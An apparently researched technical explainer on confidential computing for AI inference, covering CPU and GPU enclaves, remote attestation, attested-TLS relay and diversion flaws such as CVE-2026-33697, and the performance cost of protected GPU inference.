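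Wilke puts the tree's memory overhead at roughly 25%, and every read or write could require the processor to fetch and check several levels of the tree. Intel limited protected memory to 256 megabytes, which all enclaves on the processor shared. A language model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs 16 gigabytes, or about 60 times as much.

Making the tree taller would have slowed memory access. In *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), all Intel engineers, explain that each new level multiplies the protected memory by eight but also adds memory traffic. Three more levels would have raised protected memory from 256 megabytes to 128 gigabytes, and Intel would have needed a fourth to reach the half-terabyte it wanted for each processor. Intel could instead have stored more counters inside the processor, but protected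 memory would have grown only in proportion to the space they took up.

Intel dropped the tree from its server chips and switched to AES-XTS. To keep software attackers out, it added the ownership bit and a startup check for aliases, pairs of addresses that lead to the same place in memory. An attacker could use an alias to reach protected memory through an address that looked unprotected. AES-XTS doesn't detect changes made this way, as the tree would have. According to Intel's support pages, the switch raised the limit to 512 gigabytes per processor.

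The tradeoff was weaker protection against people with physical access to the machine. The table combines Johnson and colleagues' assessment of early SGX with Intel's 2026 assessment of its current server protections, which have a basic mode and a mode that adds cryptographic integrity.

| Property | Attacker | Early SGX | Current, basic mode | Current, with cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
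| Confidentiality | Software on the host | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity | Software on the host | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freshness | Software on the host | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidentiality | Someone with physical access | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Someone with physical access | Yes | No | Partial |
| Freshness | Someone with physical access | Yes | No | No |

The mode with cryptographic integrity adds a 28-bit tag to each line of memory. A random guess at the tag has about a one in 268 million chance of success, and Wilke reports that the processor permanently disables a memory location after a failed check, which rules out repeated guessing. But the tag is stored in the same memory chips as the data it protects, so an attacker who can restore an old line can restore its old tag too, and the check will not detect that the data is out of date.

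AMD made a similar trade-off. SEV-SNP has no tags for ordinary guest memory, and AMD's threat model excludes attacks on the memory wiring of a running machine. The chipmakers' own documents contradict one company's claim, repeated on RAND's page, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

The tradeoff was probably unavoidable for AI, since no useful language model service would fit in 256 megabytes. But it makes freshness on current servers depend on the processor blocking or detecting the host's writes. Anyone who can get around those checks can replay old data, and the encryption won't detect it.

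### Sandboxes, security modules and other enclaves

A sandbox does the reverse of an enclave by protecting the host from the program. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* includes a US government definition of a sandbox as a restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from system resources. A cloud provider needs both kinds of protection, because a customer's confidential virtual machine might contain malware. The hypervisor can still limit the resources such a machine uses and shut it down at any time.

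A hardware security module is a separate, tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request. A bank might use one to sign transactions. The module normally performs a fixed set of operations on small amounts of data, so it could hold the key to the model company's weights but couldn't run the model.

Apple's Secure Enclave is closer to a security module than to SGX or TDX. It is a separate processor inside Apple's chips that runs Apple's own software for tasks such as protecting keys and fingerprint data. Customers can't load a triage model into it. In military computing, "enclave" usually means a group of networked systems under one authority and one security policy, which is close to NIST's use of the word. The network's administrators can typically read whatever its machines are processing.

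### Cryptographic alternatives

Enclaves require the hospital to trust a chipmaker. Three cryptographic methods avoid this, although each involves trust of another kind and is much slower.

| Method | Hides the notes from the operator | Shows that the server ran the right model | What the hospital has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Yes | Yes, through a report signed by the hardware | The chipmaker and the software inside |
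| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | No | The cryptography and its own key storage |
| Secure multi-party computation | Yes | Only in stronger versions | That the servers don't collude |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes | The cryptography and, in some systems, whoever set it up |

With homomorphic encryption, the hospital keeps the only key, so a dishonest administrator or a flawed chip at the cloud provider would reveal nothing about the data. But computing on encrypted data is slow. Even with several GPUs, Cerium took 134 seconds to run an encrypted inference on Llama3-8B, a fairly small language model. Without encryption, a model of that size normally starts to answer within about a second.

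By comparison, confidential virtual machines slow ordinary processor work very little. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports a slowdown for SEV-SNP of about 4% on a standard set of integer calculations and 2% on a Java benchmark. These figures come from conventional software on AMD's 2021 generation of server chips, so they don't show how much an enclave slows a language model running on GPUs.

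Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several servers. To share the number 7, the hospital could send 52 to one server and 55 to another, with both counting only up to 99 before starting again from 0. The shares add up to 107, which becomes 7, but either share alone looks random. Each server can add shared numbers without contacting the other. To multiply them, the servers have to exchange messages or use material prepared in advance. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each word, along with other operations that are harder to compute on shares, so communication tends to be the bottleneck.

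The method fails if the servers pool their shares. Two virtual machines rented from the same cloud provider would offer little protection, because one administrator might be able to read both. The hospital would need operators with separate staff and, ideally, no common owner. In the basic versions, the hospital would also have to trust the operators to follow the protocol, because a server that deviates from it can corrupt the result.

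A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets the hospital check that an answer was computed correctly without seeing the model's weights. The model company first publishes a commitment to the weights, much like the published hash of a file. With each answer, the server produces a proof that the committed weights and the given input lead to that answer. If an administrator has changed the triage score in memory, the server can't produce a valid proof for the altered score.

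The server still sees the notes, however, and the proof shows only that the server ran the model it committed to, not that the model is good. Producing a proof also takes far more computation than running the model, so the method is better suited to auditing a few disputed decisions than to checking every patient in a busy emergency department.

The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that organisations can combine these methods with enclaves, though this generally slows the computation further. A hospital could, for instance, run each server of a multi-party computation in an enclave from a different chipmaker. An attacker would then have to break both enclaves to recover the notes.

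## Remote attestation: checking what a distant machine is running

An enclave protects the hospital's notes only if the notes go into one, but the hospital sees only the messages that the server sends back over the network. An administrator who wanted the notes could run the triage service in an ordinary virtual machine, where the hypervisor can read everything, and program it to report that it is running inside TDX. The triage scores would be the same as those from a real enclave. The hospital can't detect the switch from any message sent by ordinary software, because the administrator controls that software and can make it send anything.

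Remote attestation solves this problem by having the chip sign a report with a key that the administrator doesn't have. The report contains the enclave's measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and settings the host loaded into it. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the usual vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it for information only. The RFC defines roles and messages but no data format, so Intel's and AMD's reports are formatted differently.

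| Role | Task | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The enclave and the chip beneath it |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence | Intel or AMD |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The model company |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against a policy | A verification service, or the hospital's own software |
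| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The hospital |

### From launch to decision

1. **Measured launch.** The host loads the first code and data into the guest's memory. The chip or its firmware adds each piece to a running hash before the guest starts. The host chooses what to load but can't change the resulting hash.
2. **Challenge.** The hospital sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
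3. **Signed report.** The guest asks for a report and passes along the nonce, which goes into a field that the guest can fill as it likes. The report also lists the measurement, the firmware version and settings such as whether debugging is on. On AMD chips, the Secure Processor signs it. On Intel TDX, a separate Intel program called the quoting enclave does.
4. **Certificate chain.** The verifier checks the signature, then the certificate for the signing key, and so on up to a root key from Intel or AMD that it already stores.
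5. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the measurement with the reference values, the firmware version with the oldest one it accepts, and the returned nonce with the one the hospital sent.
6. **Decision.** The verifier passes its result to the hospital, which applies its own policy. Until it has a good result, the hospital treats the server as untrusted and sends nothing.

On AMD chips, the firmware version also affects the signing key. According to Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, the firmware derives this key from secrets unique to the chip and from the version of its trusted components. A machine with outdated firmware therefore signs with a different key than it would after an update.

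The launch measurement often covers only the first layer of software. Birkholz and colleagues describe a cascade in which a program in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system kernel before starting it. The method works only if no layer can rewrite what the layer below recorded about it.

The hospital can forward the evidence to a verifier itself, an arrangement Birkholz and colleagues compare to an employer's background check. Or the triage service can get a signed result from the verifier in advance and show it to every hospital, like a passport. With the passport arrangement, hospitals don't have to contact a verifier, but the result may be out of date by the time they read it.

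A nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the hospital sent the challenge, but the chip may have taken the measurement months earlier, when the guest started. A signed timestamp could replace the nonce, but many enclaves have no clock of their own and would have to trust the host's.

### A toy measurement

Suppose the triage program is four bytes long: 12, 7, 0 and 40. The third byte controls whether the service copies patient notes to a log, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. A toy chip starts with a measurement *M* of 0 and updates it for each byte *b*:

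new *M* = (31 × *M* + *b*) mod 997

"Mod 997" means the remainder after division by 997. An administrator changes the third byte to 1.

| Step | Published program | Measurement so far | Altered program | Measurement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 379 | 7 | 379 |
| 3 | 0 | 782 | 1 | 783 |
| 4 | 40 | 354 | 40 | 385 |

The model company has published 354 as the reference value, but the chip reports 385, so the verifier rejects the server. The administrator can't change the value in the report to 354, because the signature would no longer match.

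The administrator can defeat the toy hash by also changing the last byte from 40 to 9, which returns the measurement to 354 and lets the altered program pass. Real chips use cryptographic hash functions, which make such a match impractical to find. With SHA-256, for example, the character "0" hashes to a string beginning 5feceb66, and "1" hashes to one beginning 6b86b273.

### What a valid report proves

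A valid report proves that a genuine chip from a particular maker, at a stated firmware level, loaded code with a particular measurement into an enclave. With a nonce, it also proves that the signature is recent. Both proofs assume that nobody has stolen a signing key or tampered with the hardware. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged Intel TDX reports by attaching a device to the server's memory.

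The attestation report describes how the guest started. Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues (2025) define remote attestation as a way for owners to verify the initial state of their workload. If an intruder gets in through a network flaw an hour after launch and installs a rootkit, the launch measurement stays the same. Some designs let the guest record further measurements as it loads more software, but the intruder has no reason to record the rootkit.

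The attestation report also doesn't show that the code is safe. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation alone can't rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors. If the model company ships a version that emails some notes to its sales department, and publishes that version's measurement, the report will still match.

The attestation report also doesn't establish where the machine is. A certificate from Intel or AMD shows that the chip is genuine, but the chip could be in the cloud provider's data center or with an attacker who has attached probes to its memory. A report may include an identifier for the individual chip, but the hospital would then need a trustworthy list of the chips in the provider's building. Sardar and colleagues note that participants in the IETF's discussions have asked how a customer gets such identifiers.

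### Connecting a measurement to source code

A measurement is a string of digits and letters that means nothing by itself. If it matches the expected value, the hospital learns only that the server loaded the program the model company said it would load, and the hospital doesn't trust the model company. An article summary in Communications of the ACM describes this as the difference between authenticating code and having evidence that the code is trustworthy.

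To get that evidence, someone independent has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measured program. The second step is difficult because a compiler, which turns source code into a program, often includes the date, the names of folders on the developer's computer, or files in whatever order the disk returned them. Two honest people who compile the same source can therefore get different bytes and different hashes.

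A reproducible build removes these differences. The developers fix the versions of the compiler and every library, replace dates with a constant and sort the files. Anyone can then compile the published source and should get the same program, bit for bit. An auditor who has read the source and reproduced the measurement can vouch for the running service without access to the server. If the company won't publish its source, it can show the code to an auditor privately, but then the hospital has to trust the auditor.

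The same approach would let customers check whether Intel built the signed TDX Module from its published source code. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* also covers published documentation and external audits, and warns that such measures require investment with unclear returns.

Reproducible builds don't extend easily to model weights. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the training, and repeating it might not produce identical weights. Weights also often arrive after launch, so the measured program can contain their expected hash and load only weights that match. The hospital would then know that every patient gets the same model its doctors tested, but it wouldn't know what the training put into that model.

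Software updates change the measurement, so the list of reference values has to change too. A hospital that automatically accepts every new value from the model company must again trust the company, unless public logs of accepted versions let outsiders check them. Mistakes in the list can be serious. In August 2026, Edgeless Systems, which makes the confidential computing software Contrast, disclosed that the policies Contrast generated did not detect every substituted program image. Sardar and colleagues list this flaw as critical.

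### Attaching the report to an encrypted connection

The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol encrypts most internet traffic. The server's certificate shows the hospital that it has reached a server with the right name. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the certificate gives no assurance about the hardware and software behind that name. An attestation report supplies that assurance, but the hospital must also know that the enclave in the report is the one receiving its notes. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) warns that a valid certificate and valid attestation evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

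Suppose the hospital connects to an impostor. The impostor passes the hospital's nonce to the genuine triage enclave, gets back a report and forwards it to the hospital. Every check on the report succeeds, so the hospital sends its notes to the impostor.

The defence is to tie the report to the connection. In the TLS handshake, the exchange that opens a connection, the two sides swap values that let each compute the same secret. The server then signs a record of the messages so far with its private key. An enclave can generate a fresh key pair, put a hash of the public key in the report's free field and sign the handshake with the private key. An impostor who forwards the report can't produce that signature without the private key.

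AMD's firmware signs the contents of the free field without interpreting them. A report can therefore prove that the guest supplied a certain key, but not that the guest generated it well or kept it secret.

Engineers call the combination attested TLS. The Internet-Draft *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) sorts the designs by whether attestation takes place before the handshake, during it, or afterwards over the established connection.

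### Diversion attacks

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, has led the main work on flaws in attested TLS. His teams use ProVerif, a program that searches a description of a protocol for ways an attacker could break a stated property. ProVerif treats encryption and signatures as mathematically unbreakable, so the attacks it finds come from the protocol's logic or from extra powers the researchers give the attacker, such as a stolen key.

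Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, examined Intel's RA-TLS, which attests before the handshake, and an IETF draft that attests during it. Both sent attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the client never checked whose server it had reached. An attack on the hospital would go like this:

1. The attacker gets a genuine TDX server, runs the same triage software on it and breaks that one enclave, for example with physical access.
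2. The attacker redirects the hospital's connection to this server.
3. The server sends a genuine report with the right measurement, and the hospital accepts it.
4. The hospital sends its notes, and the attacker reads them.

The cloud provider's own server may remain uncompromised throughout. Sardar and colleagues conclude that one compromised enclave anywhere in the world could undermine all attested TLS connections of this kind. Under the assumptions of *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for protecting against physical attacks, however, diversion is a threat only if the connection ends up at a machine where such attacks are feasible. An attacker who can buy a server could still meet that condition easily. Checking an ordinary certificate alongside the report would make diversion harder, because the attacker would also need the key to the genuine service's certificate.

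### Seven bindings and CVE-2026-33697

In a second project, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, assumed that designers had already fixed diversion and looked for relay attacks during the handshake. In a relay attack, the client accepts evidence from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another. The property they tested was:

Client(*ev*, *x*) and Server(*ev*, *y*) → *x* = *y*

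If the client accepts evidence *ev* on a connection with secret *x*, and the enclave issued *ev* on a connection with secret *y*, then *x* and *y* must be the same. The team tested this for the shared secret, the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and the key that encrypts the client's data. The data key matters most because it protects the notes.

They tried seven values for the report's free field. The table combines their July list with the one in their September draft.

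| Value in the report | Where the team found it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, as listed in July |
| Client's attestation nonce | No system listed |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | No system listed |
| Server's public key | No system listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No system listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Contrast; Cocos AI 0.8.2; a Confidential Computing Consortium project; Meta's updated specification |
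| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks. A nonce alone is easy to defeat because the attacker can forward it to a genuine enclave. Bindings that use the server's public key fail only if the attacker has the matching private key, as Sardar (2026) acknowledged in a message to the IETF's TLS mailing list.

That condition matters for judging CVE-2026-33697, a publicly catalogued security flaw in Cocos AI, which is a system for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both AMD and Intel hardware, and describes an attacker who may be able to extract the temporary TLS key. The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 for severity. OpenCVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) gives local access and high attack complexity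 among the scoring details, so not just anyone on the internet could exploit the flaw.

An attacker can obtain an enclave's TLS key even if the hardware works as designed. An operator may supply the key from outside, a bug in the service may expose it, or a poor random number generator may make it predictable. Sardar and colleagues cite a 2025 flaw in which some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success, though they don't claim that it broke any attested TLS system. If the binding uses only a nonce, the attack needs no stolen key.

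The team's comparison with other flaws is less convincing. Their September draft notes that several well-known hardware attacks score between 2.5 and 5.9, and calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Two of the attacks on its list have no score. Intel and AMD exclude many physical attacks from their threat models, so the scores partly reflect which attacks the vendors agree to count.

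### The vendors' replies and the IETF's repair

Cocos AI accepted the finding in its post *TLS and TEEs* and published an advisory in March 2026. OpenCVE's entry lists measures that reduce the risk, such as stricter attestation policies and certificates from a recognised authority, but no complete workaround. In August, Cocos AI disclosed two more flaws, both rated 9.1. One let its AMD verifier accept evidence with an empty or missing free field, which removed the binding.

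The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its affected project in July, and the affected IETF draft was withdrawn a day later. Privasys, another vendor, archived its handshake-based versions in September and moved to attestation after the handshake. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) records a critical flaw in Privasys client software before version 0.5.0.

Edgeless Systems published an advisory about relay attacks in late July. Sardar and colleagues still described Contrast as vulnerable in their September draft, but OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), from later that month, limits the flaw to those versions. Sardar and colleagues also describe Meta's system as vulnerable, and their draft's dated list of replies does not name Meta. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay attack. According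 to Sardar, that review did not use formal methods.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the researchers broke one way of binding a report to a connection, not the hardware or attestation itself. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but the distinction is sound. A hospital that sent its notes over the affected kind of connection still has reason to worry.

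The IETF has set up a working group to standardise attested TLS. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a protocol that binds attestation to a TLS 1.3 connection, and for formal analysis alongside the design work. Sardar (2026) describes the group as the first at the IETF with formal analysis in its charter.

Two competing proposals place attestation at different points in the connection. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) keeps it in the handshake, while *Application Layer Attestation* (2026), which Sardar co-wrote, moves it to after the handshake. Sardar's technical argument is that evidence sent during the handshake can't be bound to the key for application data, because that key depends on later handshake messages. His team did design a stronger binding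 for use during the handshake, but it protects only the handshake key and changes an existing TLS message, which the charter appears to forbid.

Attesting later creates a different risk. In the meeting notes *SEAT*, Paul Wouters asks how to stop an application from using the connection before the attestation result arrives. A badly written hospital program could send its notes first and learn afterwards that the server had failed the check. Sardar's talk on the identity crisis in confidential computing says the formal analysis of his own proposal is still under way, so neither approach has yet been proven to fix the problem.

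### Dependence on the chipmaker

Every report has a signature chain that leads to the chipmaker. Anyone who stole Intel's keys, coerced the company, or misused the keys as an insider could certify a fake chip that reports any measurement they liked, and the hospital's verifier would accept it. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers who compromise the manufacturing process can forge evidence. A factory that generates keys outside the chip has to protect them while loading them, using other keys that also need protection. Generating the key inside the chip avoids that problem, but the factory still has to record the right public key.

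Some chipmakers also act as verifiers. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, a technical evaluation of Google's cloud, used Intel's and NVIDIA's verification services alongside open-source tools. With such a service, the same company certifies the chip and evaluates its report. An independent verifier can set stricter rules, for example by rejecting firmware that Intel still accepts. But it also relies on Intel's signature, so it can't detect a fake chip certified with Intel's key.

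The hospital can also choose to trust only certain chips. Birkholz and colleagues suggest storing the keys of specific machines, or having the machines' owner run its own endorser, so that a genuine chip in the wrong hands fails the check. *TEE Anchor* builds on this idea by requiring proof that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation, in addition to the chipmaker's signature. This would help against diversion to an outsider's server, but that organisation would usually be the hospital's cloud provider, whose endorsement doesn't protect the hospital if the provider itself attacks the machine.

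Using chips from two makers makes tampering easier to detect but exposes patient data to more attacks. If the hospital runs the same triage model on an AMD server and an Intel server and compares the scores, an attacker has to corrupt both to give a wrong answer unnoticed. But both servers hold the patient's notes, so an attacker can read the notes by breaking into either one. To protect confidentiality as well, the hospital would need multi-party computation, which takes far more computing power.

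## Protecting computation on GPUs and what it costs

The triage service's confidential virtual machine protects data in the processor and its memory, but a large model does most of its arithmetic on a GPU. The GPU has its own memory and exchanges data with the processor over PCIe, the standard link for add-on hardware. The processor's enclave ends at that link. Devices can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so to use an ordinary GPU, the virtual machine has to copy the notes and weights into shared pages, where the host can read them.

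The host can also access the GPU directly. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of NVIDIA GPUs, explains that an administrator can normally read and change a GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe. An administrator who wanted the weights could therefore copy them from the GPU without touching the enclave.

### Built-in protection, bridging, and doing without a GPU

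GPUs are the most common kind of accelerator, a chip built to speed up a model's arithmetic. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI company Anthropic, describes two ways to bring an accelerator inside the protected area.

Chipmakers can build the protection into the accelerator. The chip then receives encrypted data, decrypts it only in its own private memory and encrypts the results before sending them out. It also turns off debugging tools and signs a report about itself. In the purest version, only the accelerator holds the key, and the CPU passes along data it can't read. NVIDIA's design also needs an enclave on the CPU, because software there has to decrypt the hospital's notes and encrypt them again for the GPU.

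The alternative, for an accelerator that has no enclave of its own, is bridging. An enclave on the processor controls the accelerator, and the processor or hypervisor prevents anything else from using it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "not airtight", because data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted and some side-channel attacks may work. They say a secure system would still need memory encryption and isolation inside the accelerator.

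A hospital with a small model could also run it without a GPU. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Meta's Llama2 models entirely on Intel processors. For the model with seven billion weights, running on one processor, SGX reduced performance by about 5 to 6% and TDX by about 6 to 11%, compared with the same machine without an enclave or virtual machine. Part of TDX's overhead came from virtualisation. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine, TDX reduced performance by 3 to 7%.

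Larger models fared worse. When a model used two processors, TDX's overhead rose to 12–24%, partly because the hardware encrypts traffic between the processors and partly because Intel's driver placed data in the wrong processor's memory. SGX's overhead reached 230%. A model with 70 billion weights needed both processors and generated text more slowly than people read.

Chrapek and colleagues also compared rental prices and found that a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a processor with Intel's TDX when the machine handled few requests at once, but the difference disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests. The result for small jobs favours Intel, which supplied funding and hardware for the study.

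### NVIDIA's design, from boot to a running model

NVIDIA introduced GPU enclaves with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and kept them in Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. The outline below combines Gu and colleagues' analysis with NVIDIA's own account, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

1. **Confidential boot.** The operator switches on confidential mode, which takes effect when the GPU resets. Small security processors inside the GPU check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and blocks the host from reaching it.
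2. **Encrypted session.** The GPU driver inside the guest and the firmware inside the GPU agree on a shared secret. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for different engines, directions and kinds of traffic.
3. **Staging buffers.** The guest encrypts data and puts it in a shared page, called a staging buffer or bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return the same way.
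4. **Encrypted commands.** The processor tells the GPU what to compute by sending it commands. These pass through shared memory too, so the guest encrypts or signs them.
5. **The GPU's report.** The guest checks a signed report from the GPU before it lets any program use it.

Data in the staging buffers has stronger cryptographic protection than data in the server's main memory, which is encrypted with AES-XTS. The sender and receiver each keep a counter that increases with every message and changes how the next one is encrypted. Unlike with AES-XTS, the same message therefore encrypts differently each time it is sent, and the GPU rejects an old message because it no longer matches the current counter.

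Gu and colleagues tested the barrier around an H100 by reading about 4.2 million register locations from the host. About 8% returned data in ordinary mode, but only 1,042 (about 0.02%) did in confidential mode. NVIDIA hasn't published what those registers contain, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them matter.

The team also traced six routes by which data passes between the guest and the GPU. The route for managing the GPU encrypted the contents of commands but not the bookkeeping data around them. A malicious host could follow the progress of commands and change the markers that show which command comes next, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder them. The duration of large transfers also gave some indication of their size.

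Gu and colleagues reported these flaws to NVIDIA. They found no exposed notes or weights, but they couldn't examine the route that matters most for a triage model. Applications send their data and computations through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, whose main components are closed source. Gu and colleagues describe their account of how CUDA protects that traffic as speculation.

### Links between GPUs

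A model too large for one GPU has to run on several, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between its chips. Hopper GPUs don't encrypt this traffic. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA left it unencrypted for speed. Hopper's confidential mode for multiple GPUs assigns all eight GPUs in a server to a single virtual machine, so no other customer uses the links, but someone with physical access could still read the traffic. Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs.

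### Joining the GPU's report to the processor's

NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts, it combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which signs its reports. The checking software inside the guest sends a nonce and gets back a report with 64 measurement records. The software verifies the certificate chain up to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own stored copy of the root so that a tampered driver can't supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked and downloads the expected measurements for that driver and firmware.

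The hospital also needs the processor's report, because the GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware in confidential mode, but not which program is sending it data. The processor's report covers the guest, including the software that checked the GPU. NVIDIA's verification service can evaluate both reports together, and the model company can then release the key to its weights. The GPU check therefore depends on the processor's report being genuine, and an attacker with stolen processor keys can defeat it.

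*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) timed the joint check on a server with Intel TDX and an H200. The check averaged 1.16 seconds over 100 runs. It would probably take longer in a real deployment, because the test ran the verifier on the same machine and stored Intel's certificates there in advance. The software also skipped the check of Intel's signature, since the processor was a pre-production model, and ignored GPU measurements it didn't recognise. The delay normally occurs once, at startup, not with each patient.

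### Whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted

Hopper doesn't encrypt its memory, so the notes and weights are stored there in readable form, and the GPU protects them by blocking access. The memory is in the same package as the processor chip, which makes its wiring hard to reach, but NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, RAND's requirements for protecting the weights of the most valuable models include resistance to physical attacks, and RAND found the H100's resistance inadequate.

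The evidence conflicts on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt the memory inside their package. Chrapek and colleagues wrote that the B100 adds memory encryption, and Asad and Grunseid describe data as encrypted even in the B200's memory. But neither team tested this, and Asad and Grunseid leave GPU memory out of their detailed list of what the hardware encrypts. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encrypted links on Blackwell but don't mention encryption of the memory in the package. A customer who needs it should ask NVIDIA to confirm it. The answer is clearer for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU whose memory chips are outside the package, because NVIDIA's release notes state that it encrypts the traffic to those chips.

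NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, extends the protected area from one server to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA lists as in full production, joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) reports that the rack encrypts data on every link. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says GPU memory is protected, but this could mean that access is blocked, as on Hopper, rather than that the memory is encrypted.

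Attestation also gets harder at that scale, because a customer must verify that dozens of GPUs, processors and switches form one trustworthy system. In the programme for the CC Summit (2026), NVIDIA called this a challenge. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

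Other companies' accelerators were further behind in early 2026, when elsiejang1 surveyed the public documentation.

| Accelerator | Enclave on the chip | Encryption of the chip's own memory |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA Blackwell B200 and B300 | Yes | Conflicting accounts |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA Rubin | Yes | Unclear |
| Google TPU | No, as of early 2026 | None documented |
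| AWS Trainium | No, as of early 2026 | None documented |
| AMD Instinct | No, but a processor enclave can control it | Unclear |

At an industry workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed to elsiejang1 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, though Google's latest TPU checks its firmware at startup. AWS isolates customers through its Nitro system and can verify software before releasing weights to it, but this doesn't provide an enclave on the Trainium chip. AMD uses a stronger form of bridging that encrypts the PCIe link, though the accelerator still depends on the processor's enclave.

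These differences matter to a company that runs one model on several kinds of chip, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and can look for it on the least protected machine. Anthropic, for example, uses NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Trainium.

### Five measurements of the cost

Published estimates of the slowdown range from about 1% to more than 60%. The studies below all measured throughput, the number of tokens or requests that a server completes per second, with confidential mode on and off. Besides those by the three teams already mentioned, they include *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* by Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The table gives losses as a share of the ordinary server's throughput.

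| Study | GPU and model | Throughput lost | Authors' affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100; Llama2 7B | 4.4 to 7.5% | ETH Zurich, with Intel support |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100; Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | About 10 to 17% | Anonym and Mozilla |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200; Llama 3.1 8B | Reported as 35 to 63%, probably 26 to 39% | TU Dresden; Scontain, a confidential computing vendor; STACKIT, a cloud provider |
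| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s; several models | About 1 to 3% when well configured, 30 to 40% on stock software | Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor |
| NVIDIA | B300 server; Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0 to 7.5% | The GPU's manufacturer |

Chrapek and colleagues rented a confidential and an ordinary version of the same machine type from Microsoft's cloud. They served the model with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The performance loss shrank as they increased the input length and the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU handles together.

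Wang and colleagues ran two tests on an H100 rented from Google's cloud. In one, they sent requests at a fixed rate, and total throughput was lower on the confidential server than on the ordinary one, by 15.0% for the smaller model and 17.5% for the larger. The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the confidential server's throughput instead of the ordinary server's. The average wait for the first token was 22% longer for the smaller model and 28% longer for the larger. But the paper reports waits of at least 280 seconds even on the ordinary server, so most requests were probably queued. The added delay might be quite different on a server with spare capacity.

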